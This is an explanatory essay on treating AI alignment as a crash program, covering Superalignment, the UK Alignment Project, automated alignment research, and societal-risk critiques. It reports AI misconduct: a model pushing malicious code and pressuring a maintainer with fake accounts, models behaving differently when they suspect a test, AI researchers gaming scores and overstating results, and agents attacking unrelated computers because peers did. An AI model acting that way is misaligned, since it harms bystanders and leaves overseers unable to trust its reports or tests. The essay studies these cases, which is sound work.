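In May 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made one of the first proposals in Politico. He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and cooperate on safety research. The companies would have to train and test the riskiest models in secure, government-owned data centers, and outside scientists could study how large models work inside. Later that month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would gather the best minds of a generation to solve the technical problem of building safe AI.

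*A+AI* (Byrd, 2024) is mostly about nearer threats such as faked videos, but it also recommends a crash project under international control and gives more detail about its size. The project's goals would include more reliable chatbots, alignment, and better detection of faked media. Byrd cites a proposal that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, which would mean about one safety researcher for every two others. He estimates that the world had about 500 safety researchers and 50,000 to 100,000 other AI researchers, so safety research would have to grow to between 25,000 and 50,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 at its peak, not counting construction workers.

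Hiring that many people quickly would be hard even with unlimited money. *Industrializing a small field*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, uses the Manhattan Project as a model for turning AI safety from a community into an industry. According to a related post by Boyd Kane, training fellowships reject more than 95 percent of qualified applicants because there are too few experienced researchers to supervise them.

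Other proposals combine safety with winning a race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How Trump can make AI safe*, calls for a Manhattan Project that would keep AI under human control while preserving America's technological lead. When a safety problem warranted a delay, managers of a project with both aims would probably often choose speed, because they can measure a lead over a rival more easily than they can measure safety.

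Neither Byrd's list of goals nor Salon's "safe AI" has an obvious end point, and Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* argues that the Manhattan Project's approach does not work without a clear target. Byrd quotes Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, who objected in a 2023 Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it.

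Byrd saw some truth in this objection and suggested that a small team, including philosophers, work out what the project should do before it grew. That is sensible, and close to what Richard Nelson advised for hard social problems, but it postpones the crash program until somebody has answered the objection.

Kaushik and Korda's sentence combines disagreement about how to make AI safe with disagreement about what "safe" means. Researchers can respond to the first by trying several methods in parallel, as Apollo's engineers compared three routes to the moon. The second is more serious, and common. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that defining AI safety as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI fits poorly with how people in the field talk, partly because many of them reserve the term for catastrophes. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* compares two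 American policy texts, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a California bill on the most powerful models, and concludes that a model could be safe under one and not the other. Even within the field, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard views than its interviewers had expected.

A program limited to alignment would avoid some of this disagreement. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about human extinction can both want AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. The program would leave out many of the harms people mean by AI risk, but it would have a defined problem to work on.

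Another objection is that the government no longer controls the technology. Observer Research Foundation's *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea* estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money and that Google spent about $200 billion on AI research over a decade. This is a good reason to doubt that a government could build the best AI on its own, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could pay for safety research, which needs less money and which companies have less incentive to fund.

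### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The closest thing to a crash program on alignment so far was run by a company, OpenAI. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's goal included producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problems had been solved.

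The team had a deadline, a budget and a test, which is more than most of the public proposals included. But the test was whether other experts would agree, whereas the Apollo 11 crew did not need to persuade anyone by argument that they had landed.

The team's best-known experiment, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, dealt with a problem that future supervisors may face: people will have to train systems that know more than they do. Nobody could test this directly, so the researchers used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a stronger model on the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of its own ability the stronger model showed:

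share of gap recovered = (result with weak supervisor − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90 percent if it had learned from correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak model's answers instead and reaches 75 percent, it has recovered half the gap. With an improved method, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2 and performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what companies do when they align a model.

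Ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated an account that the team had not received even "a fraction of that amount".

This is weak evidence about whether anyone can solve alignment, since the team had less than a quarter of its allotted time and apparently far less than its budget. It is better evidence that a company paying for a crash program on safety has to keep choosing it over products it could sell. OpenAI could use the same computers to build and run those products, while NASA had no more profitable use for a Saturn V rocket than sending people to the moon.

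### The Alignment Project

Governments have less reason to divert the money, but so far they have offered much less of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder in the field had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before, so this was still a substantial addition. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development.

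By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Of this, £5.6 million came from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached a shortlist and 60 received money. That is an average of £450,000 each if the whole fund went to them. The 60 include:

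- a plan by LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language that people can read;
- work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget;
- an attempt by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

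Like a crash program, the project backs many approaches at once, but it has no common target or deadline. It looks more like a broad search, which makes sense when nobody knows which method will work. Its future is also uncertain. The February announcement promised a second round that summer, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to make other academic grants.

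Most of the grants are less than a year old, so there are few results yet. One comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which the project partly funded. Midtraining comes after a model has learned from a vast amount of general text and before its developers train it to act as an assistant. The developers train the model on many documents describing how it should behave, hoping it will adopt the underlying motive and apply it in situations its later training doesn't cover.

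Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model sends out trading ships. Some copies of the model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. The researchers finally gave each copy decisions where the two motives conflicted. They also repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to favor the motive that the model had *not* read about. These are the results for the largest model:

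| Motive in the documents | How often the model followed it | After changing 2% of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

A few contrary examples outweighed a huge amount of midtraining text. Midtraining also did little to fill gaps in the examples. When the examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without midtraining. Midtraining raised a smaller model's rate from 26 percent to 37 percent.

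This is the kind of clear, repeatable experiment that Nelson thought made a field advance. The result was discouraging for this technique, although Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better, unpublished versions. Anyone who had only talked to the charter-trained model would have missed the change, because after it was given the contrary examples, its answers in conversation still supported the charter about as often as before.

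### Why alignment might be solvable

Leike, who went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, has since written an essay whose title describes alignment as unsolved but increasingly solvable. His more detailed argument goes back to a 2022 essay on a "minimal viable product" for alignment, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People do not have to work out now how to align a system far more capable than themselves.
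2. They only need to build a system that does alignment research about as well as they do, and align that one well enough to trust its work.
3. They can check its work, because judging a piece of research is usually easier than producing it.
4. Many copies of the system can then help to align a somewhat more capable successor, and people can repeat the process.

The first two steps narrow the goal, much as Kennedy's advisers replaced a vague worry about Soviet power with the goal of landing on the moon. The third step, like the verifier's law, depends on work being easier to check than to do.

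Leech and colleagues, who were hopeful about sharpened versions of AI's hard problems, write that much AI research works as a competition on a fixed task, which the organizers score using data that competitors have ideally never seen. One such contest, in labeling photographs, did much to popularize the neural networks behind today's AI. Making AI safe may be a wicked problem, but researchers can test parts of it within days, such as whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Leech and colleagues acknowledge, though, that people dispute how well success on fixed tasks carries over to the real world.

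Defining a problem precisely can also leave out the hardest part of it. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) argues that alignment with human values has no "well-definable target", because people's values differ. It calls instead for mathematical guarantees based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any rational being who acts for a purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Other researchers have already verified a version of this argument with a computer proof checker, but that confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises. An AI system could understand the proof and still not act on it, as many people do with moral arguments.

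Some good evidence supports the engineering view. Today's models usually try to do what users ask, and developers can change a model's behavior by changing its training, measure the effect, and apply what they learn to the next version. Schools have never been able to retrain an identical pupil under different conditions. Others are not persuaded. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the problem has no solution and that a solution would not be enough even if one existed.

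### No mature science and no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, also think alignment is a technical problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity could solve it in principle but is nowhere near doing so, and that racing to build superhuman AI with present methods would cause human extinction.

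Developers cannot explain in much detail why a trained system does what it does. As part of their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners had recipes and grand hopes but no theory for predicting what would work. Lemon juice worked against scurvy long before anyone could explain why, which partly answers this argument. But a training method that works for unknown reasons could become less effective without anyone noticing when developers apply it to a new kind of system, as the navy's scurvy remedy did after the navy switched from lemons to limes.

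The other part is the difficulty of learning from mistakes. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing it fail, but a space probe is out of reach after launch, and a misaligned system capable of overpowering humanity would leave nobody to build a better one. Researchers can experiment freely on weaker systems, but they also need to know how a system will behave once people can no longer correct it, which they cannot find out by trying.

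This objection is strongest if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) instead predicts gradual, uneven improvement by many developers, with no single moment when general AI arrives. Weaker systems would then probably fail visibly first, and people could learn from those failures. But a gradual transition is also a problem for Leike's plan. *Six Thoughts* predicts that AI will speed up safety research, but that companies will start using AI in important jobs at the same time, without pausing for the automated researchers to finish first.

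The case depends on whether methods that work on systems people can control will keep working on systems they can't. Aircraft designers trust wind tunnels because they have often compared the results with real flights. Alignment researchers can do something similar on a smaller scale by predicting how the next generation of models will behave and then checking. A long record of accurate predictions would be a real reason for confidence, though it would cover only models that people could still switch off.

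Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, rather than a government crash program, because they doubt that money and urgency can make an immature science reliable in time. In the terms of the moon-and-ghetto argument, they think alignment has a technical fix that is not yet available, like the light reactor that the nuclear-powered bomber needed, although the bomber's sponsors could cancel the project safely.

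### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI could do most of the research, an immature science might not stay immature for long. Anthropic tested this in a study published in April 2026, using the problem the Superalignment team worked on, in which a strong model learns from a weak supervisor. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model then worked on it for five days, running their own experiments and sharing their findings, and recovered 97 percent for about $18,000.

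The result is impressive, but it was much weaker outside the original problem. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new mathematics questions and 47 percent on programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on a full-size commercial model. Some of the AI researchers also raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the test, so people still had to inspect how each score came about.

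Anthropic chose this problem because a computer can score the results numerically. Research without such a score has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and they were about AI in general rather than alignment. Still, the failure is what one would expect if AI is better at building and running experiments than at deciding what they show.

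A score does not guarantee success either. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in October 2026 that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their write-ups also overstated the results. A reader could catch this by checking the score, but might have been fooled if the question had no score.

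*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether automated research can do as much as Leike's plan requires. It cites a short note arguing that some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify". Researchers can test a new way of teaching a model mathematics by checking whether its scores improve, and a failure does little harm. They can't safely run a direct test of whether a very capable system will stay obedient when nobody can restrain it, because they would have to stop restraining it. They can still look for indirect evidence, but people have to judge how strong it is, and experts who reviewed the same evidence might disagree.

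It would therefore help to know which parts of alignment research have safe and reliable checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open question, asking which research directions are relatively easy to automate and which ready-made projects a national AI program should hand over first. Even a partial list would be useful, because AI could quickly do the checkable parts while the people now doing them moved to the rest.

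### Models that mention the test

The UK AI Security Institute met a version of this difficulty in 2026. In July, during a test of computer-security skills with internet access on and some safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. For its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario many times with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which looks like progress on alignment, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested.

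The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. A model that attacks less may have become less willing to harm people, or it may behave differently when it thinks somebody is watching. The following figures are invented to show how a large improvement could be misleading:

| | Runs | Attacks | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, which never mentions a test | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Newer model, all runs | 100 | 12 | 12% |
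| Newer model, when it mentions a test | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Newer model, when it does not | 30 | 12 | 40% |

Overall, attacks have fallen by more than two-thirds. But in the 30 runs where the newer model does not mention a test, it attacks exactly as often as the older one did. If real situations resemble those runs, the newer model may be no safer in use.

Splitting the runs this way does not settle the matter, because the newer model might have behaved well in the other 70 runs anyway, and mentioned the test only because something in them looked artificial. It might also suspect a test without saying so. Thinking a scenario is imaginary could even make a model attack more freely, because it believes nobody can be hurt. In the institute's replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce its attacks, although it often said that attacking would be harmful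 when researchers asked it separately.

So the institute's measure of progress has moved in the right direction, but nobody can yet say how much of the movement reflects safer behavior. More realistic tests would help, and so would watching what models do in ordinary use, much as surveys of crime victims provide a check on police records. But serious attacks in ordinary use are rare, so it could take a long time to notice a difference between two models, and developers cannot responsibly wait for people to be harmed to get the data.

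### Replacing the internet's cryptography

An AI system can create a risk by doing exactly what its developers asked, so some of the danger from AI is unrelated to alignment. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

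Engineers had been preparing those standards for another reason. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could undo some of the most important of these calculations. Nobody had built such a machine by 2016, but that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, asked cryptographers worldwide for replacements for the methods that relied on them.

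The search worked much as a crash program should, though more slowly. NIST accepted 69 candidates, and cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's designs. In 2022 two researchers broke a promising one called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, which eliminated it. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024, so a working replacement existed before the AI companies found the new weaknesses.

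Organizations still have to install the new cryptographic standards. This task is bounded, because an organization can list the systems that use the old methods and replace them. An engineer can check which method a system is using. Few people besides criminals and some spies want breakable cryptography, and the new standards protect a bank in the same way whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

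Parts of the switch to post-quantum encryption have been easy. By late 2025, more than half of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles connections for millions of websites, was using it. As with Apollo, few outsiders had to do anything, because a handful of browser makers and network companies had updated the software at both ends.

Elsewhere, thousands of organizations have to act separately. Old cryptography is built into payment terminals, factory equipment, cars and medical devices, and many owners do not know where all of it is. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing the federal government's old cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. Replacement can also be slow. Researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data is genuine, in 2005, but the main browsers kept trusting it on websites until 2017.

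The new findings have given organizations a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027. Three days before they announced this, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs. A government can order its departments to comply and refuse to buy from suppliers that don't, much as Medicare required hospitals to desegregate. It has less influence over a small foreign manufacturer whose devices are already in use.

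The switch cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored, hoping to read them later, and nobody can prove that the new methods will never fail. On November 30, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some mathematical problems related to those behind two of the standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break either standard and advised organizations to continue the switch, but expected the attack to improve. For this reason, security agencies advise organizations to install systems whose cryptography they can replace again with a software update. A hospital whose scanners have the old methods built into their chips may have to wait until it can afford new scanners.

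## The case that AI risk is a societal problem

With cryptography, a fix already exists and organizations mostly have to install it. Some researchers think much of AI risk is harder to fix, because people disagree about what a safe AI system should do and because obedient systems can also do harm. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes one of the broadest versions of this case in his November 2026 paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe.

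Großmann argues against the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and then build freely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants AI development to stop until someone solves it. Großmann thinks a solution may never come, and that waiting for one could delay protections people already need.

### Whose values should an AI system follow?

Alignment leaves open whose intentions an AI system should follow, and Großmann doubts that "intention" is precise enough. It could mean a literal instruction, the goal behind it, or whatever result the person would have approved. If people choose among these only after something has gone wrong, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and "misaligned" becomes another word for "harmful". Großmann imagines an AI system that in 2000 invents the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Its owners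 would have been delighted, but if chatbots later did terrible damage, anyone who judged by results would have to call that system misaligned.

He recommends fixing the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Somebody then has to choose the target, and reasonable targets conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two neighborhoods apply to a bank for loans, and 50 from the first and 20 from the second would repay. An AI system that predicts repayment perfectly approves exactly those 70. It judges everyone by whether they will repay, but it approves half the applicants from one neighborhood and a fifth from the other. A system that approves 35 people from each neighborhood treats the two equally, but it has to refuse 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who will not. People call both rules fair, and better predictions cannot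 settle which to use, because the first system already predicts perfectly. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that researchers on fairness in machine learning often face this kind of conflict, because some of their criteria cannot be satisfied together.

The social norms that AI systems are meant to follow also change over time, and Großmann thinks the systems may help to change them. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may come to accept that the systems should act more independently. A developer who then asks users whether a system is behaving well is partly measuring that system's influence on them.

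Großmann cites a proposal by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and want to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. A standard puzzle from voting theory shows what he means. Three people have to decide how a chatbot should treat medical questions:

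| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Refer to a doctor |
| Ben | Answer with warnings | Refer to a doctor | Answer fully |
| Chloe | Refer to a doctor | Answer fully | Answer with warnings |

Two of the three prefer full answers to warnings, two prefer warnings to referrals, and two prefer referrals to full answers. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the voting order chooses the rule.

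This difficulty is real, but legislatures have worked despite it for centuries. Most people obey laws they voted against because they accept the way their country makes laws, so a fair process only has to produce an answer the losers can accept. Such a process is harder to imagine for a chatbot that people use in nearly every country, and for now a few companies make most of these choices. Großmann also agrees that developers can build useful systems without resolving every conflict among their objectives. His first claim is therefore a good reason not to leave the choice of values to engineers, but it has little bearing on whether engineers could make a system follow values that someone else has chosen.

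### What a guarantee would require

Großmann's second claim is that no one can guarantee good behavior from a complex system in every situation it might face. He concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, such as keeping an AI system to a list of approved actions.

Part of his argument comes from computer science. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can check every possible program for misbehavior, and that even simple questions about a neural network can take impractically long to answer. These worst-case results don't prevent people from checking a particular program. In 2009, for example, researchers proved that the core of a small operating system called seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. But they had a precise specification and wrote the code so that they could prove things about it, and nobody has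 either a specification or code like that for a trained network with billions of numbers.

Developers can test a system instead, but tests leave a gap. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. A failure rate *p* is hard to reconcile with this result if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so the highest rate still in the running is roughly the one where:

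(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes a million tests without a failure might still fail three times in every million uses. If people use it a billion times a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day. This calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. Großmann worries that these rare failures will add up, and that some may spread from one system to another.

Großmann considers a more ambitious approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It would combine a mathematical model of the world, an exact definition of safety, and a program that checks the AI system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the definition, and that nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of an open and changing world.

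Nobody asked Apollo for a general guarantee. NASA could not promise that a crew would come home, and Apollo 13's crew nearly didn't. Whether approximate alignment is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. A company might tolerate 3,000 bad answers a day and correct them as users complain, but nobody could tolerate even one failure that put a system beyond human control. Großmann's argument supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that there would be no second try after such a failure, though he wants to spend money now on making society more resilient.

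### Obedient systems that do harm together

Großmann's third claim is the most important for the moon-and-ghetto argument because it would hold even if researchers solved alignment. One of his examples is software that directs police patrols, which Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. In a simplified case, two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 11 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. The software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the officers record two crimes there every day. After a month, the records show 71 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. Every record is accurate and the software has done what the department asked, but the department now has a false picture of where crime happens.

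AI can also overwhelm institutions by making legal activities very easy. A government agency can read every public comment on a new rule because writing one takes effort. If an AI system can write thousands of them in a minute, the agency may no longer be able to tell what the public thinks, even though each comment is legal.

Groups of AI systems add another difficulty. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built organizations out of models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. These organizations achieved business goals more effectively than single systems but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that neither this experiment nor the similar studies he cites established that the individual systems were perfectly aligned, so the worse ethical results may have come from faults those systems already had.

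The same uncertainty applies to a real incident in 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The evaluator METR classed this as misalignment, and better training of each agent might have prevented it. But a test of one agent working alone might have missed the problem, since the agent gave the others' behavior as a reason to continue. The attack did little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

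### Gradual disempowerment

Großmann's examples mostly involve limited harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary, useful AI could eventually cost humanity its control over the future, without any system seizing power. They start from the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that these institutions have always needed people to do the work. AI could weaken both, roughly as follows:

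1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs, including making decisions, producing art and providing companionship. A firm that keeps employing people loses business to one that doesn't, so the change goes ahead even if few people want it.
2. Wages make up less of the economy. Firms can earn more by serving other firms and the owners of AI than by serving ordinary households, and what those households buy has less influence on what anyone produces.
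3. Governments need fewer workers to tax and fewer people to serve as soldiers and officials. They lose a practical reason to keep the population healthy, educated and content.
4. AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and believe, so people have less influence over their own culture.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Workers who have lost their bargaining power turn to the government for protection at a time when the government needs them less.

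To illustrate the third step, suppose taxes on wages provide 70 percent of a government's revenue. An epidemic that keeps a tenth of workers at home then costs it about 7 percent of its income. If wage taxes provide only 10 percent, the same epidemic costs it 1 percent. The government may still protect its citizens out of decency or because they vote, but it has little financial reason to.

Countries that live on oil money are a rough precedent. Many of their governments tax citizens lightly and pay little attention to what those citizens want. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive an influx of oil money if they are in place first.

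Retired people provide a stronger objection. They do little paid work, yet Congress raised their Social Security benefits enough to halve poverty among them, largely because they vote. Someone who accepts the argument could answer that votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. So far people have held all these jobs, and enough of them might refuse an order to ignore an election. A government with obedient machines in those jobs would not face that risk.

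*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving while people lose control. That assumption is doubtful if AI undermines the economy until it collapses, since companies cannot make advanced chips without a working world economy. The objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because the economy they describe could grow quickly while fewer of the gains reached people.

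Gradual disempowerment is very unlike a moon landing because it has no end state and no device would remove it. It would also be hard to recognize, because its early stages look like ordinary automation. People also disagree about how much control they want to keep. In November 2026 Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought very advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans. Amodei replied that people should not give up governing themselves to become safer or more efficient. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work and make more of their decisions. Most people would reject being governed by machines, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will hand over so much work and so many decisions that this rejection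 will stop mattering.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think the risk lies mainly in society, but they expect it to be much smaller. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. After a method has been invented and turned into products, people usually take decades to reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners, for example, needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals and banks, which have to satisfy regulators, insurers and lawyers.

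On this view, safety depends mostly on how people deploy a system. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords. More safety training does little about this, but email filters and warnings from banks can stop the theft. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build many such defenses. They are wary of limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on those companies not to fail.

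Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit's group, emphasize institutions, but the two groups disagree about whether those institutions will keep working. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators can deal with AI much as they dealt with cars and medicines, and will have years to correct their mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is weakening the institutions people would be relying on to do this. Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions shape what AI does, but adds that institutions also respond to new incentives, and not always well.

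The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may need years to approve a new model, but its developer can use it immediately to design the next one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research still has to pass through slow institutions before it changes the world. That is true for medicine and banking, but the OpenAI agents attacked outside computers even though no hospital or bank had adopted them.

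### Competition between developers

The employees' statement also describes why their companies find it hard to slow down, which is that each one is under intense pressure not to do so alone. A simple example shows how this can happen even among companies that all fear a disaster. Two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it evenly if they move at the same pace, but if only one slows down, the other takes $80 billion. The chance of a disaster that destroys the whole market is 10 percent if both race, 6 percent if one slows down, and 2 percent if both do. Each company can then expect to earn, in billions of dollars:

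| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A: 49, B: 49 | A: 19, B: 75 |
| **Company A races** | A: 75, B: 19 | A: 45, B: 45 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by racing, and B earns more by racing whatever A does. So both race and expect 45 each, although they could have had 49 each by slowing down together. The figures are invented, and they leave out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else. That harm makes racing even worse for society than for the companies.

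These two companies agree on the goal and on what causes what, so in Thompson and Tuden's table they would have the easiest kind of problem. But neither has a promise it can rely on the other to keep. Agreeing on the goal may be enough when one organization is in charge, as NASA was, but rivals also need a binding agreement.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The companies also asked the government to make the slowdown apply to everyone. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, disagreed.

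In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

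The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how much time this buys. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compares it with waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that would start at 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates:

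| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new frontier model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay gains only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model it starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all of these figures are very uncertain. But even if the true figure were several times higher, Anthropic would lose much more time from its lead than the world would gain, as one would expect when a company slows down alone.

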